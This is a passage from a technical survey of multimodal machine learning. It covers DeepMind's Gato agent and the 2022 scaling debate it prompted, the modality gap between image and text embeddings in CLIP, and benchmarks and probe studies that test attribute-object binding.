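Gato could still have an internal picture of its surroundings despite the mask. Othello-GPT represents the board although it was trained only on moves, and Gato might likewise encode a block's position because the expert's next command depends on it. But encoding the present state would not show that Gato can predict the result of an action the expert would never take.

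### Prompting with a demonstration

Many of Gato's tasks look alike at the start. The same simulated arm in front of the same table might have to open a drawer or push a button, and the first image may not show which. To identify the task, Reed and colleagues began 25% of the training sequences with part of another episode of the same task, recorded from the same expert, instead of using a task number. Half of these parts came from the end of the episode, which showed the goal already achieved, and the rest came from random points.

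To run Gato on a control task, its developers prompted it with part of a successful demonstration, by default the first 1,024 tokens. Gato then received the first observation and produced an action one token at a time. The environment carried out the action and returned a new observation, and the cycle repeated.

This resembles giving a language model a few worked examples, but the demonstration mainly indicates which of its trained tasks Gato should perform. Reed and colleagues had hoped Gato could also learn new tasks from a prompt, but they found that the context was too short to hold enough of a tokenized demonstration. They instead fine-tuned the weights for new tasks, with mixed results.

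### Training data and scores

Gato was trained on 604 tasks. Control tasks made up 596 of them and about 85% of the training samples. Text and image-text datasets supplied the rest. Most of the control data came from other networks that had learned the games and simulations by reinforcement learning. For some environments, the team kept only episodes that reached at least 80% of the expert's return. Training took about four days on 256 of Google's TPU chips.

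Gato scored at least 50% on more than 450 tasks, on a scale where a random agent scores 0% and the expert scores 100%. Each result averages 50 attempts. Gato had trained on all of these tasks except a few that were held out, so the scores measure how well one network can store and reproduce many skills.

The count also depends on how tasks are divided. DeepMind Lab, a first-person game world with mazes and objects to collect, accounts for 254 of the 604 tasks. The expert for these was a single agent that trained on 18 procedurally generated tasks and then played all the others without further training. Reaching half its score on 200 levels shows less variety than learning 200 separate skills would, and some of its scores may be easy to match.

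Gato's results in other domains were uneven. In Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, it passed half the expert's score on 44 of 45 tasks but passed 90% on only 3. In BabyAI, where an agent follows written instructions in a grid of rooms, it passed 80% of the expert's score on nearly every level. On the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of physical problems such as balancing a pole, it reached half the expert's score on 21 of 30 tasks when it received the simulator's state.

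The Atari scores are the most informative, because Reed and colleagues also trained a specialist with the same architecture and number of parameters on Atari alone. Gato matched or beat the average human on 23 of 51 games. The specialist beat the average human on 44, and on the other 7 the experts that supplied the training data also scored below the average human. So the architecture could learn the games from the available data. The comparison doesn't show whether Gato did worse because it had to use the same weights for other tasks or because Atari made up only about a fifth of its training samples. Reed and colleagues took the gap as a sign that a larger Gato would do better, and said they had kept the network small enough to control a real robot in real time.

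In a robot test, Gato had to put a red block on a blue one and ignore a green one, using shapes it had not trained on. It succeeded in roughly 50% of trials, against 49% for a baseline built for that task, according to *One Model, Hundreds of Tasks*, a summary published by DeepLearning.AI. Gato's other skills neither visibly helped nor hurt its performance on this task.

Gato's replies in conversation were often superficial or wrong, and in one published sample it names Marseille as the capital of France. With 1.2 billion parameters and only about 15% of its training on language and images, Gato was a poor language model even for 2022.

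Reed and colleagues also compared networks with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters. After the same number of training tokens, the larger networks had clearly higher average scores. The three results suggest a trend, but these were again scores on the training tasks, so they don't show whether a larger network does better by storing more separate skills or by finding more that the skills have in common.

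### A map of Gato's embeddings

In one analysis, Reed and colleagues examined whether the network treats different modalities alike. They took 100 episodes from each of 11 tasks, cut a stretch of 128 tokens from each episode, and averaged the tokens' vectors at layer 12, halfway through the network. They reduced the averages to 50 dimensions with principal component analysis, then to two with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together.

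On the resulting map, much of the data from web pages with images overlaps with plain text. Tasks with actions form their own clusters, and tasks from the same domain lie near each other. A pole-balancing task left out of training landed next to another Control Suite task.

A network that recorded only the format of its input could produce much the same map. A stretch of a web page may be mostly text, and its average would then land near text even if the network handled the pictures separately. The overlap therefore does not establish a shared representation of pictures and words. Format could also explain the action clusters, because Atari and robot episodes differ in the number of patches, the kinds of token and their order.

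A t-SNE map can't preserve all the distances from 50 dimensions in two, and the gaps between its clusters don't reliably show how far apart the original vectors are. Averaging over 128 tokens also hides whether Gato represents a patch showing a cup similarly to the word "cup". The map is reasonable evidence that Gato's middle layer distinguishes tasks, but without an intervention on the network, it can't show that one part encodes "cup" for both picture and word.

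### The 2022 dispute about scale

Gato started an argument about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually taken to mean AI with at least the ability and range of a human mind. The journalist Tristan Greene had written that nothing in the paper pointed toward AGI. Nando de Freitas, one of the paper's senior authors, replied on Twitter on 14 May 2022, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" His list of remaining problems, which The Next Web's *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI* (2022) prints in full, went beyond adding parameters to include safety, efficiency, faster sampling, better memory, more modalities and innovative data. He thought that solving these problems would deliver AGI, and that large networks would create and manipulate symbols without any special design.

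There was plenty of room to scale Gato. *DeepMind's generalist AI, Gato*, an explainer from the time, cites an estimate by the researcher Lennart Heim that training Gato would cost about $50,000 on Google's cloud, compared with more than $11 million for PaLM, a large language model of the same year. Performance also improved with size across the three models compared. Gato's short context, one of its clearest weaknesses, was the kind of engineering problem de Freitas had listed.

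Greene called Gato a bundle of narrow models, comparing it to a console that stores 600 games rather than one game that people can play in 600 ways. This is literally wrong, since Gato has one set of weights, not separate models, but it could still be right about how the weights behave. A network can reproduce 600 skills without using anything from one skill in another, and its scores on the training tasks would look the same as those of a network that shares what it learns across skills.

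In *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, Gary Marcus (2022), a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, argued against extrapolating from past successes. He wrote that systems such as Gato mixed brilliant results with errors no healthy child would make. His main example was the image generator DALL-E 2, which failed to draw a red cube on top of a blue one. He thought the same problems with reliability and with combining parts into wholes had persisted since 1988, and that larger networks would not necessarily fix them. He wanted researchers to borrow more from what is known about human reasoning. Most of his evidence concerned other systems, though, and an image generator's error in 2022 is a poor guide to how far a policy like Gato could go.

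Murray Shanahan, who worked at DeepMind, also had doubts. Marcus quotes him as seeing "very little in Gato to suggest that scaling alone" would bring human-level generalisation. This objection is the narrowest and the hardest to answer from the paper, because the paper's scaling curve measures performance on familiar tasks.

In a post on 17 May, Yann LeCun argued that scaling is necessary but not sufficient, because some basic concepts are still missing and nobody knows how many (reproduced in Choe, *AGI vs. Human-Level AI*, 2022). He thought researchers might be close to one of them, a general form of self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from raw data without labels. The Decoder's *General AI through scaling* (2022) reports that he regarded models like Gato as a sign of some progress.

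LeCun holds that a machine needs a model of how the world changes. A larger Gato with the same loss would still not be trained directly to predict those changes, because the loss masks out observations. De Freitas could answer that predicting experts' actions well enough requires such a model, just as predicting Othello moves requires a representation of the board. Gato was too small, and its tests too close to its training data, to settle the disagreement.

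More than three and a half years later, Marcus wrote in *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead* that the leading AI conference had vindicated his criticism. He was arguing against the claim that scaling large language models is enough for AGI, which is narrower than what de Freitas had proposed. AI systems have also changed in more than size since 2022, so their successes and failures don't clearly show what a bigger Gato would have done.

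### JAT and GEA

DeepMind did not release Gato's weights or its control data, which made its results hard for others to check. Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues (2024), in *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some*, built an open counterpart called JAT and published the network and its dataset. JAT represents each observation with one vector and each action with another, while Gato uses a token for every number and patch, so the same context length covers many more timesteps in JAT. In BabyAI, JAT came close to the experts it imitated, but on Atari it fell far short of them, so covering more timesteps did not remove the gap.

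Szot, Mazoure and colleagues (2024), a team from Apple and Georgia Tech, made larger changes in *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents*. They started from LLaVA-OneVision, a pretrained model that already handled text and images, and turned it into a Generalist Embodied Agent, or GEA. They wrote button presses as ordinary words, such as "right". For continuous commands, they trained a tokenizer that codes a whole action as two tokens. The first token represents one of 512 approximations, and the second represents one of 512 corrections. An arm with seven motors thus needs two tokens per action, where Gato's bins would need seven.

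GEA first learned to imitate 2.2 million successful episodes from robots, games, navigation and phone apps. It then practised in three simulated environments using reinforcement learning. Practice raised its success rate from 60.5% to 82.5% at picking up objects in unfamiliar simulated houses, and from 15.5% to 50% at planning household chores. On tasks it had not practised, the average rose only from 69.5% to 70.5%.

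Szot and colleagues attribute the gain to a weakness of imitation that also affects Gato. Expert demonstrations contain few mistakes, so they show few recoveries. If the imitator drifts slightly off course, it sees a scene unlike its training data, makes a larger error and drifts further. In a smaller version of GEA, practice in the simulator raised success at picking up objects from 57% to 83%. Training it on 10,000 of its own successful attempts made it worse, as did training on a fixed set of 10,000 attempts that included failures and rewards. The model seems to have learned something from acting and seeing the results that it did not learn from recordings.

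Pretraining also mattered. After imitation training, a network of the same design with no pretrained weights picked up objects in 9% of trials. Success was 9.5% when only the language part was pretrained, 34.5% when only the visual encoder was, and 57% when both were. The encoder was a version of SigLIP, a descendant of CLIP, and it contributed a good deal to controlling the simulated robot. Training on all domains together also worked better than training on each alone, though by less than a point on video games.

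The differences from Gato itself are smaller. GEA scored 94.7% on Meta-World against Gato's 87%, and 32.7% of expert performance on Atari against 31%. On BabyAI it scored 91.1% against Gato's 93.2%, but it worked from images and had about a hundredth as many demonstrations. The scores are only roughly comparable because Gato trained and tested on its own versions of the tasks, some of them less varied. A specialist model trained on imperfect play and the rewards it earned reached 85% on Atari. GEA had not trained by playing Atari itself, so its low score is more consistent with the limits of imitation than with a shortage of pretraining.

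Szot and colleagues acknowledge that GEA can't control an arbitrary new body or work in an arbitrary new environment without further training. Its context covers only the three previous observations, which they suggest may be why it is worse than a specialist at navigating a house. Its imitation loss, like Gato's, covers text answers and actions but not observations. Reinforcement learning adds one prediction about the future, an estimate of the reward still to come, but a separate small network makes it, and GEA doesn't use that network after training.

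## Measuring the space: why image and text embeddings stay apart

A map of Gato's embeddings is hard to interpret, partly because Gato's training gives the distances between them no particular meaning. Distances between CLIP's embeddings are meaningful because CLIP is trained to match images with captions by cosine similarity, so researchers can measure where images and captions lie in its space. Photographs occupy one region and captions another, so a photograph of a cup lies in the same region as photographs of bookshelves rather than next to the caption "a cup".

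Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this modality gap on 5,000 photographs and captions from MS-COCO. With $u_i$ for the embedding of image $i$ and $v_i$ for that of its caption, the gap vector is the difference between the two averages:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i$$

For CLIP, the gap vector has a length of 0.82. This is large, because every embedding has a length of 1, so two embeddings can be at most 2 apart. Liang and colleagues found similar gaps in contrastive models of video, medical images and amino-acid sequences.

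### Cones and the shift experiment

The gap exists before training starts. In a ResNet with random weights, pairs of photographs have an average cosine similarity of 0.99, so the embeddings lie in a narrow cone. Training widens the cone but doesn't remove it. The average similarity is 0.56 in a trained ResNet and about 0.5 in each of CLIP's encoders, whereas random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions have a similarity near 0.

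Liang and colleagues call this the cone effect and attribute it to the non-linear steps between a network's layers. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The vectors (1, −1) and (−1, 1) point in opposite directions, but ReLU turns them into (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are only at right angles. They proved that, under mild conditions, a random layer followed by ReLU very probably increases the cosine similarity of two inputs. The effect repeats with each added layer.

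Each set of random weights produces a different cone. CLIP's two encoders start with different weights, so their outputs start apart. They would start apart even if both encoders received the same photographs.

That leaves the question of why training doesn't bring the cones together. In the shift experiment, Liang and colleagues took the trained CLIP, moved all the images and texts towards each other along the gap vector, and rescaled every embedding to length 1:

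$$u_i' = \frac{u_i - \lambda\Delta}{\|u_i - \lambda\Delta\|}, \qquad v_i' = \frac{v_i + \lambda\Delta}{\|v_i + \lambda\Delta\|}$$

Increasing $\lambda$ from zero narrows the gap. At CLIP's final temperature of 0.01, the contrastive loss was lowest at the original distance of 0.82 and rose as the gap closed. At higher temperatures this rise gradually disappeared, and closing the gap lowered the loss.

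### Why correct matching leaves room for a gap

CLIP's loss depends only on differences between similarities. If every similarity $s_{ij}$ in a batch changes by the same constant $c$, the probability of the right caption for image $i$ becomes

$$\frac{e^{(s_{ii}+c)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(s_{ij}+c)/\tau}} = \frac{e^{c/\tau}\,e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{e^{c/\tau}\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} = \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

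The constant cancels, as it does for the choice among images. SigLIP's loss has a learned bias that can absorb the constant instead.

A gap between the clouds produces almost exactly this kind of change. Let the unit vectors $p_i$ and $q_j$ encode the content of image $i$ and text $j$. Add one coordinate that is $\gamma$ for every image and $-\gamma$ for every text, and shrink the rest to keep the length at 1:

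$$u_i = \big(\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\;p_i,\ \gamma\big), \qquad v_j = \big(\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\;q_j,\ -\gamma\big)$$

$$u_i \cdot v_j = (1-\gamma^2)\,p_i \cdot q_j - \gamma^2$$

The term $-\gamma^2$ is the same for every pair, so it cancels out in the loss. The factor $1-\gamma^2$ shrinks the differences between similarities, which has the same effect as raising the temperature from $\tau$ to $\tau/(1-\gamma^2)$. If the content vectors of images and texts have the same average, the gap has length $2\gamma$. A gap of 0.82 at a temperature of 0.01 then gives the same loss as no gap at a temperature of 0.012.

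Suppose a cup and a bookshelf have content vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and $\gamma$ is 0.6. The photographs are at (0.8, 0, 0.6) and (0, 0.8, 0.6), and the captions at (0.8, 0, −0.6) and (0, 0.8, −0.6). The photograph of the cup has a similarity of 0.28 with its own caption and −0.36 with the other, so CLIP would match it correctly. But its similarity with the photograph of the bookshelf is 0.36, because sharing a medium raises similarity more than sharing content in this example. CLIP's loss never compares two photographs, so it doesn't directly penalise this.

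The same algebra may explain why closing the gap can raise the loss. Suppose that, with no gap, CLIP gives a wrong caption a similarity 0.05 higher than the right one. At a temperature of 0.01, that error adds about 0.05/0.01 = 5 to the loss. A gap of 0.82 shrinks the difference in similarity, which reduces the added loss to about 4.2. The gap therefore lowers the loss from unavoidable errors, which are large when the temperature is low. Liang and colleagues found this pattern when they simulated six image-text pairs on a sphere, with two pairs mismatched so that each image lay closer to the other's text. At low temperature, closing the gap required passing through a region of higher loss. This region disappeared when they removed the mismatch.

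### Which explanations have held up

The separate cones that image and text embeddings occupy before training cannot fully explain the gap between them. Liang and colleagues trained one CLIP model from ordinary random weights and another after rotating the text embeddings onto the image embeddings. The gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30 in the first model and from 0.04 to 0.75 in the second. Training therefore created a gap where there had been almost none, although the starting point still affected its size.

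In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) also removed the difference between modalities. They gave two encoders identical starting weights and trained them to match two altered copies of the same handwritten digit. At a temperature of 0.01, the encoders' outputs moved 0.75 apart, and a linear classifier could tell with 100% accuracy which encoder had produced an embedding. At 0.09, the distance was 0.07, and the classifier did little better than guessing. The networks were tiny, but the result shows that a gap can form without separate cones or different kinds of data.

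At its theoretical minimum, the contrastive loss does not keep image and text embeddings apart. Yi, Douady and Chen (2025), in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, proved that with unlimited data and powerful enough encoders, the loss is lowest when each image coincides with its text. They also found that confining each modality to a cone does not change this, because the centres of the cones still come together at the lowest loss.

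In practice, training may never close the gap. In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) point out that the loss and its gradient are both close to zero once each item is clearly nearest to its true partner, with or without a gap. They also analysed how two tight, well-separated clusters move during training. At first, the images nearest the text cluster move away from it and the farthest ones move toward it, until all the images have the same coordinate along the gap. The texts do the same relative to the image cluster. Once each image also pairs off with exactly one text, the pushes and pulls along the gap cancel. Training then continues to align the clusters in every other direction but leaves the gap in place.

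The learned temperature further slows the closing of the gap. Once most pairs match, a model can reduce its loss either by narrowing the gap or by lowering the temperature, since both magnify the differences between similarities. Yaras, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning*, showed that the reduction comes mostly from lowering the temperature. Under their assumptions, the gap after training time $t$ cannot shrink faster than in proportion to $1/(\log t)^2$. At that rate, going from a thousand steps to a million would only cut the gap to a quarter. The gap in a CLIP model they trained on 2,048 pairs for 10,000 steps followed the predicted curve. They also found that mismatched pairs widen the gap early in training, which explains why closing it before training does not work.

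Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Two Effects, One Trigger* that the gap arises mainly because images carry more information than their captions, so the image encoder can't predict which details a caption will mention. To test this, they made images of digits that varied in thickness, size, colour and other attributes, then changed how many of these attributes the captions named while keeping the images the same. They also altered the captions in a real dataset of 12 million image-caption pairs.

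Mager's experiment with digits weakens that conclusion, because a gap appeared even though both encoders received the same kind of input. But sparse captions may still matter because they make some matching errors unavoidable. If a caption such as "my new mug" fits a hundred photographs in the batch, no encoder can reliably pick the right one. The random rotation, cropping and noise applied to the digits probably had a similar effect. If so, the imbalance is an important source of errors in web data, and the low temperature turns those errors into a gap.

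Researchers still disagree about what causes the gap. Yi and colleagues argue that it comes from dimension collapse, in which the embeddings of each modality use only some of the available dimensions. If images and texts collapse onto different planes, the lowest possible loss leaves a gap equal to the smallest angle the planes can form. Chowers and colleagues reply that collapse is neither necessary nor sufficient, because their simulated clusters began with equal spread in every direction and still ended up apart. But those clusters lost their spread along the gap during training, so some flattening may help the gap last even if it doesn't start it.

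### Whether closing the gap helps

Across 98 contrastive models, Schrodi and colleagues found that smaller gaps went with better performance after accounting for model size and other factors, which had a stronger influence than the gap. Without that adjustment, the comparison was misleading, with larger gaps going with slightly better performance. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026), the gap mostly shrank as the encoders grew, but zero-shot performance did not improve correspondingly.

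Changing the gap within one model also gives mixed results. Liang and colleagues shifted CLIP's embeddings by a range of amounts and reported the best accuracy on each dataset. On satellite photographs, accuracy rose from 54.1% to 56.5% with a smaller gap. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it rose from 90.1% to 90.8% with a larger gap. The range included no shift, so the best accuracy could not have been lower than the original.

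The method of closing the gap can matter more than how far it closes. Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on MS-COCO and swapped some images with their captions in each batch, so that some of the wrong answers came from the same modality as the query. A gap then raises the loss, because an unrelated image can lie closer to the query image than the correct caption does. Swapping 1% of the pairs cut the gap from 0.88 to 0.12 and raised zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 51.9% to 54.0%, with no loss in retrieval. Swapping 50% cut the gap to 0.05, but accuracy fell to 46.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning with the temperature raised to 0.7 cut the gap to 0.02, but accuracy fell to 15.5%.

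A smaller gap should help most with grouping items by meaning. Retrieval works as long as the right caption scores above the others, but a clustering algorithm uses distances among all the items. In the example with the cup and the bookshelf, it would put the two photographs in one group and the two captions in another. Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics*, shifted the embeddings of a model trained on video clips until the gap was zero. V-measure, a score from 0 to 100 for how well the groups match the true categories, rose by 17.5 points, while retrieval barely changed.

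They also trained models with extra loss terms that pull true pairs together and spread different pairs apart. On MS-COCO, this cut the gap from 0.47 to 0.03 and raised the V-measure from 13.0 to 23.6, but the share of queries with the right item ranked first fell from 74.6% to 70.3%. Some of the improvement in grouping probably came from effects of the new loss other than the smaller gap, because training with a fixed temperature had already cut the gap to 0.12 and left the V-measure at 13.0.

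Chowers and colleagues give a different reason to close the gap, which is that it makes CLIP's choices more robust. When CLIP chooses between two captions, the boundary is a plane halfway between their embeddings, and noise in those embeddings tilts it. A tilt of 2 degrees moves the boundary by about 0.035 at a distance of 1 from the captions, but only half as far at a distance of 0.5, so choices are more stable when the image and text clouds are closer together. They proved this for noise that averages to zero and a gap at right angles to the variation within each cloud. In tests on several models, closing the gap made choices more stable under random noise and rounding of the embeddings, without reducing accuracy. It also raised accuracy when they rephrased the answers in a visual question-answering test, even though rephrasing doesn't meet the proof's assumptions.

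In *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, Sharma and Saxena (2026) compared four operations that researchers have described as removing the gap. They first found the main direction along which image and text embeddings differ. It accounted for at least 94.4% of the squared distance between the centres of the two groups in all 23 combinations of model and dataset. They then tested each operation on CLIP and SigLIP in zero-shot classification, retrieval between images and captions in both directions, and retrieval from a pool containing both. The table gives the average changes in score, in points out of 100.

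| Operation | Classification | Standard retrieval | Mixed pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract each modality's average position along the gap direction | −2.1 | −6.9 | +13.2 |
| Delete that direction from every embedding | −2.1 | −7.1 | +13.5 |
| Delete it and rescale every embedding to length 1 | −9.1 | −14.3 | +12.2 |
| Subtract each modality's full average, then rescale | +2.5 | −1.4 | +16.9 |

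Reducing the gap improves retrieval from a mixed pool of images and text every time, because the gap makes a photograph query rank other photographs above its own caption. Before any reduction, the score across a larger set of such tests was close to zero, partly because only the matching item from the other modality counted as correct.

The losses in classification seem to contradict Chowers and colleagues, who closed the gap without losing accuracy, but the two groups shifted the embeddings in different directions. In Sharma and Saxena's tests, class names differed in their positions along the gap direction. If "bookshelf" lies further along it than "cup", subtracting an offset from a photograph's embedding changes its similarity to the two phrases by different amounts. This changed 27% of the predictions, and slightly more became wrong than became right. Chowers and colleagues avoided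 this by first removing from the gap vector any component along directions in which the captions vary.

### What distances say about shared meaning

The length of the gap vector doesn't depend on which caption belongs to which image. Shuffling all the captions in MS-COCO would change neither the average image embedding nor the average text embedding, so the gap would stay the same. A large gap is therefore not evidence that CLIP fails to connect pictures with words, and a model could have every pair wrong with a gap of zero. Image and text embeddings can also remain distinguishable when the gap is zero. After Sharma and Saxena subtracted the full averages, the two distributions still differed in 21 of 23 cases.

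Comparing relations within each cloud is more informative because it tests whether the two modalities share a structure. Schrodi and colleagues averaged the embeddings of each class in several image datasets, ranked each class's neighbours, and compared the rankings between images and texts. Their measure is 0 for identical rankings and averages 0.5 for unrelated ones. On CIFAR-10, CLIP scored 0.34 and SigLIP scored 0.50. On four sets of 100 classes, both models scored between 0.49 and 0.51, about what chance would give.

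Such low agreement is surprising in models that match class names with photographs so well. This may be because the measure counts the whole ranking equally, including whether a cup is closer to a tractor or to a whale, so the closest few neighbours could agree without changing the score much. Still, the result is evidence against a strong form of shared structure, in which the text embeddings would be a shifted copy of the image embeddings, and it helps explain why a shift alone does not reliably improve performance.

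Measurements like these also depend on which distinctions the test data contains. A model could give almost the same embedding to a photograph of a red cup beside a blue bowl and a photograph of a blue cup beside a red bowl, and it could do the same with their captions. Neither measuring the gap between image and text embeddings nor ranking object classes would reveal this confusion.

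## Matching tests: which attribute belongs to which object

A swap test gives a model an image and two captions that contain the same words but pair the attributes and objects differently, then counts how often the correct caption scores higher. For a photograph of a red cup beside a blue bowl, the captions could be "a red cup and a blue bowl" and "a blue cup and a red bowl". A model that only detects "red", "blue", "cup" and "bowl" can do no better than the 50% expected from guessing, because all four are in the image and in both captions. To pass, the model needs binding, which means representing which attribute belongs to which object.

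For a dual encoder such as CLIP, the outcome depends on a single number. Let $u$ be the embedding of the image, $v$ that of the right caption and $v'$ that of the swapped one. Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, calls the difference between the two scores the binding margin:

$$M = u \cdot v - u \cdot v' = u \cdot (v - v') \le \|v - v'\|$$

CLIP passes when the margin $M$ is positive. Because $u$ has length 1, $M$ can't exceed the distance between the two captions' embeddings. A text encoder that ignored word order would give both captions the same embedding, so $M$ would be zero however good the image encoder was.

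### Winoground and ARO

Each set in *Winoground* (2022) has two images and two captions, and each caption matches one of the images. *Compositional Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Large Multimodal Models* (2023) reused its 400 sets to test models that generate text. The text score counts the sets in which a model picks the right caption for each image. The image score counts those in which it picks the right image for each caption, and the group score counts those in which it does both.

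A model gets a set fully right only if each correct pairing scores higher than both wrong ones. Random scores would do this in one set out of six, or 16.7%. A model that ignores arrangement does worse than random, because it picks the same image for both captions and so always gets one wrong.

On a subset of 28 sets with symbolic images, crowd workers had a group score of 92.9% and CLIP had 3.6%, or one set. On 23 sets whose images came from the same series, people scored 91.3% and CLIP scored zero. CLIP picked the right caption for both images in 39% of the symbolic sets, but the right image for both captions in only 4%. Probably one of the two images tended to score higher with both captions, and the change in wording shifted the scores too little to reverse this.

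Some failures on Winoground have causes other than binding errors. On 17 sets that depend on pragmatics (what a speaker would intend), people scored only 41.2%. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis that found that 19.5% of the examples need complex reasoning and 12.5% contain unusual text.

ARO, from *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022), is much larger and tests attributes, relations and word order with one image at a time. In *BindCLIP* (2026), Song, Zhang and colleagues found that a large CLIP model chose the right caption for 61.6% of 28,748 attribute items and 53.8% of 23,937 relation items. The ARO team argued that CLIP does poorly because it can match captions to images in an ordinary training batch using only an unordered list of concepts. Their remedy, NegCLIP, continues CLIP's training with word-swapped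 captions among the wrong answers.

### Passing without the image

If a test shows one image and offers the captions "a horse eating grass" and "grass eating a horse", a model can pick the plausible caption without looking at the image. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found biases that allow this in every benchmark of this kind it examined. Blind models, which received only the captions, outscored the best vision-language models. Winoground guards against this because a blind model prefers the same caption for both images and so gets a text score of zero.

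Hsieh and colleagues had a language model write fluent, sensible but wrong captions for their own benchmark, then filtered the examples to reduce the remaining biases. When they retested methods meant to improve composition, including training on swapped captions, the gains were much smaller than earlier tests had suggested.

SugarCrepe also has a shortcut. Some of its wrong captions add a phrase to the right one, so choosing the shorter caption is nearly always correct for these pairs. Song and colleagues found only 35 such pairs with captions of equal length. A simple method that compared caption words with image patches scored 1.81 points higher than CLIP on the whole benchmark, but the advantage disappeared when Song and colleagues kept only pairs of equal length. The total score is therefore a poor measure of binding. CLIP got 78.4% of all items right, but only 62.3% of the 666 that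 swap two attributes.

Song and colleagues also ran What'sUp, a test that uses pairs of photographs showing the same objects in different positions. CLIP got both photographs right in 4 of 410 pairs, and their own method did so in 17.

### What CLIP's embeddings contain

A margin near zero could mean that the encoders discard information about which attribute goes with which object, or that both keep it but in forms that don't line up when CLIP takes the dot product. *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) separates these possibilities by examining each encoder on its own.

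The test used three sets of synthetic scenes with two objects each. CLEVR contains coloured shapes, and PUG:SPAR contains animals. In PUG:SPAR, an animal on the left is blue or grassy and one on the right is red or stony, so a model could infer the attribute from the position. The third set, PUG:SPARE, prevents this by varying attributes and positions independently. When choosing between the right caption and one with the attributes swapped, CLIP had an accuracy of 0.56 on CLEVR, 0.51 on PUG:SPAR and 0.50 on PUG:SPARE.

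Next they froze the encoders and trained linear probes. For each object, such as the cube, one probe predicted its colour from the image embedding and another from the text embedding. The test data contained only combinations of object and attribute that were absent from the probes' training data, so the probes could not rely on memorising that cubes are red. The probes chose among eight attributes, or four in PUG:SPAR.

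| Scenes | CLIP's matching | Image probe | Text probe | Matching after a linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 0.56 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| PUG:SPAR | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| PUG:SPARE | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

As the number of objects in a CLEVR scene increased, the text probes stayed above 0.8, while the image probes fell from about 0.9 to about 0.6. In a search task, every image contained many green spheres and red cubes, and half the images also contained one red sphere. Both kinds of image therefore contained the same colours and shapes. A linear classifier trained on CLIP's image embeddings still detected whether the red sphere was present with an accuracy above 0.80 in scenes of up to 35 objects, while matching the images against captions stayed at chance.

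The last column of the table shows accuracy after a fix by Koishigarina and colleagues. They left both encoders unchanged and multiplied each text embedding by a matrix $A$, so the score became $u \cdot Av$. They trained $A$ on correct and swapped captions. On held-out data, accuracy rose from 0.58, 0.53 and 0.50 to the values in the table. The share of cases in which the correct caption ranked first among all PUG:SPARE captions rose from 0.06 to 0.90.

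A small example shows how a matrix can do this. Let the first coordinate encode which objects and colours are present, and let the encoders store the arrangement in different coordinates:

$$u = (0.8,\ 0.6,\ 0), \qquad v = (0.8,\ 0,\ 0.6), \qquad v' = (0.8,\ 0,\ -0.6)$$

Both captions score 0.64 with the image, although either embedding alone shows which attribute belongs to which object. Applying a matrix that moves the text embedding's third coordinate into second place raises the right caption's score to 1 and lowers the swapped caption's to 0.28. The probes' weights on PUG:SPARE are consistent with this, as the cosine similarity between the image and text weights was 0.09 before the mapping and 0.65 after it.

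The gains were smaller on ordinary photographs. After training on COCO captions, the map raised CLIP's accuracy from 0.63 to 0.69 on ARO's attribute items, from 0.63 to 0.82 on its relation items, and from 0.62 to 0.74 on SugarCrepe's swaps. NegCLIP, which retrains the whole network, reached 0.71, 0.81 and 0.75 on the same three tests. The map slightly reduced accuracy at naming single objects.

If a fixed linear map can recover the right matches, the encoders must already have kept enough information to make them. At least for simple scenes, then, much of CLIP's error comes from poor alignment between its image and text embeddings rather than from information the encoders lost.

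### How much the probes prove

The probes can recover which attribute belongs to which object in the same scenes where CLIP's matching is at chance, so CLIP is an unusually clear example of a network that encodes information without using it.

The probes' scores should also be compared with a better baseline than guessing. Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders to detect attributes without linking them to objects, and probes still scored 0.66 on their image embeddings and 0.85 on their text embeddings. In a follow-up, *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) used probes to identify the objects in a scene from the embeddings of encoders with random weights. The probes scored 0.71 for images and 0.60 for text, against 0.96 and 1.00 for CLIP. An untrained network scrambles its input without destroying the information in it, and a probe trained on labelled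 examples can recover some of that information. Training the encoder still raised the scores considerably, and in the search for the red sphere an untrained encoder did no better than chance.

Uselis and colleagues also asked whether CLIP encodes combinations by a general rule. They found that the embedding of a two-object scene is roughly the sum of two object vectors. Subtracting the vector for one object and adding another gave an embedding that behaved like that of the edited scene. But a sum of separate colour and shape vectors cannot bind, because

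$$\text{red} + \text{cube} + \text{blue} + \text{sphere} = \text{blue} + \text{cube} + \text{red} + \text{sphere}$$

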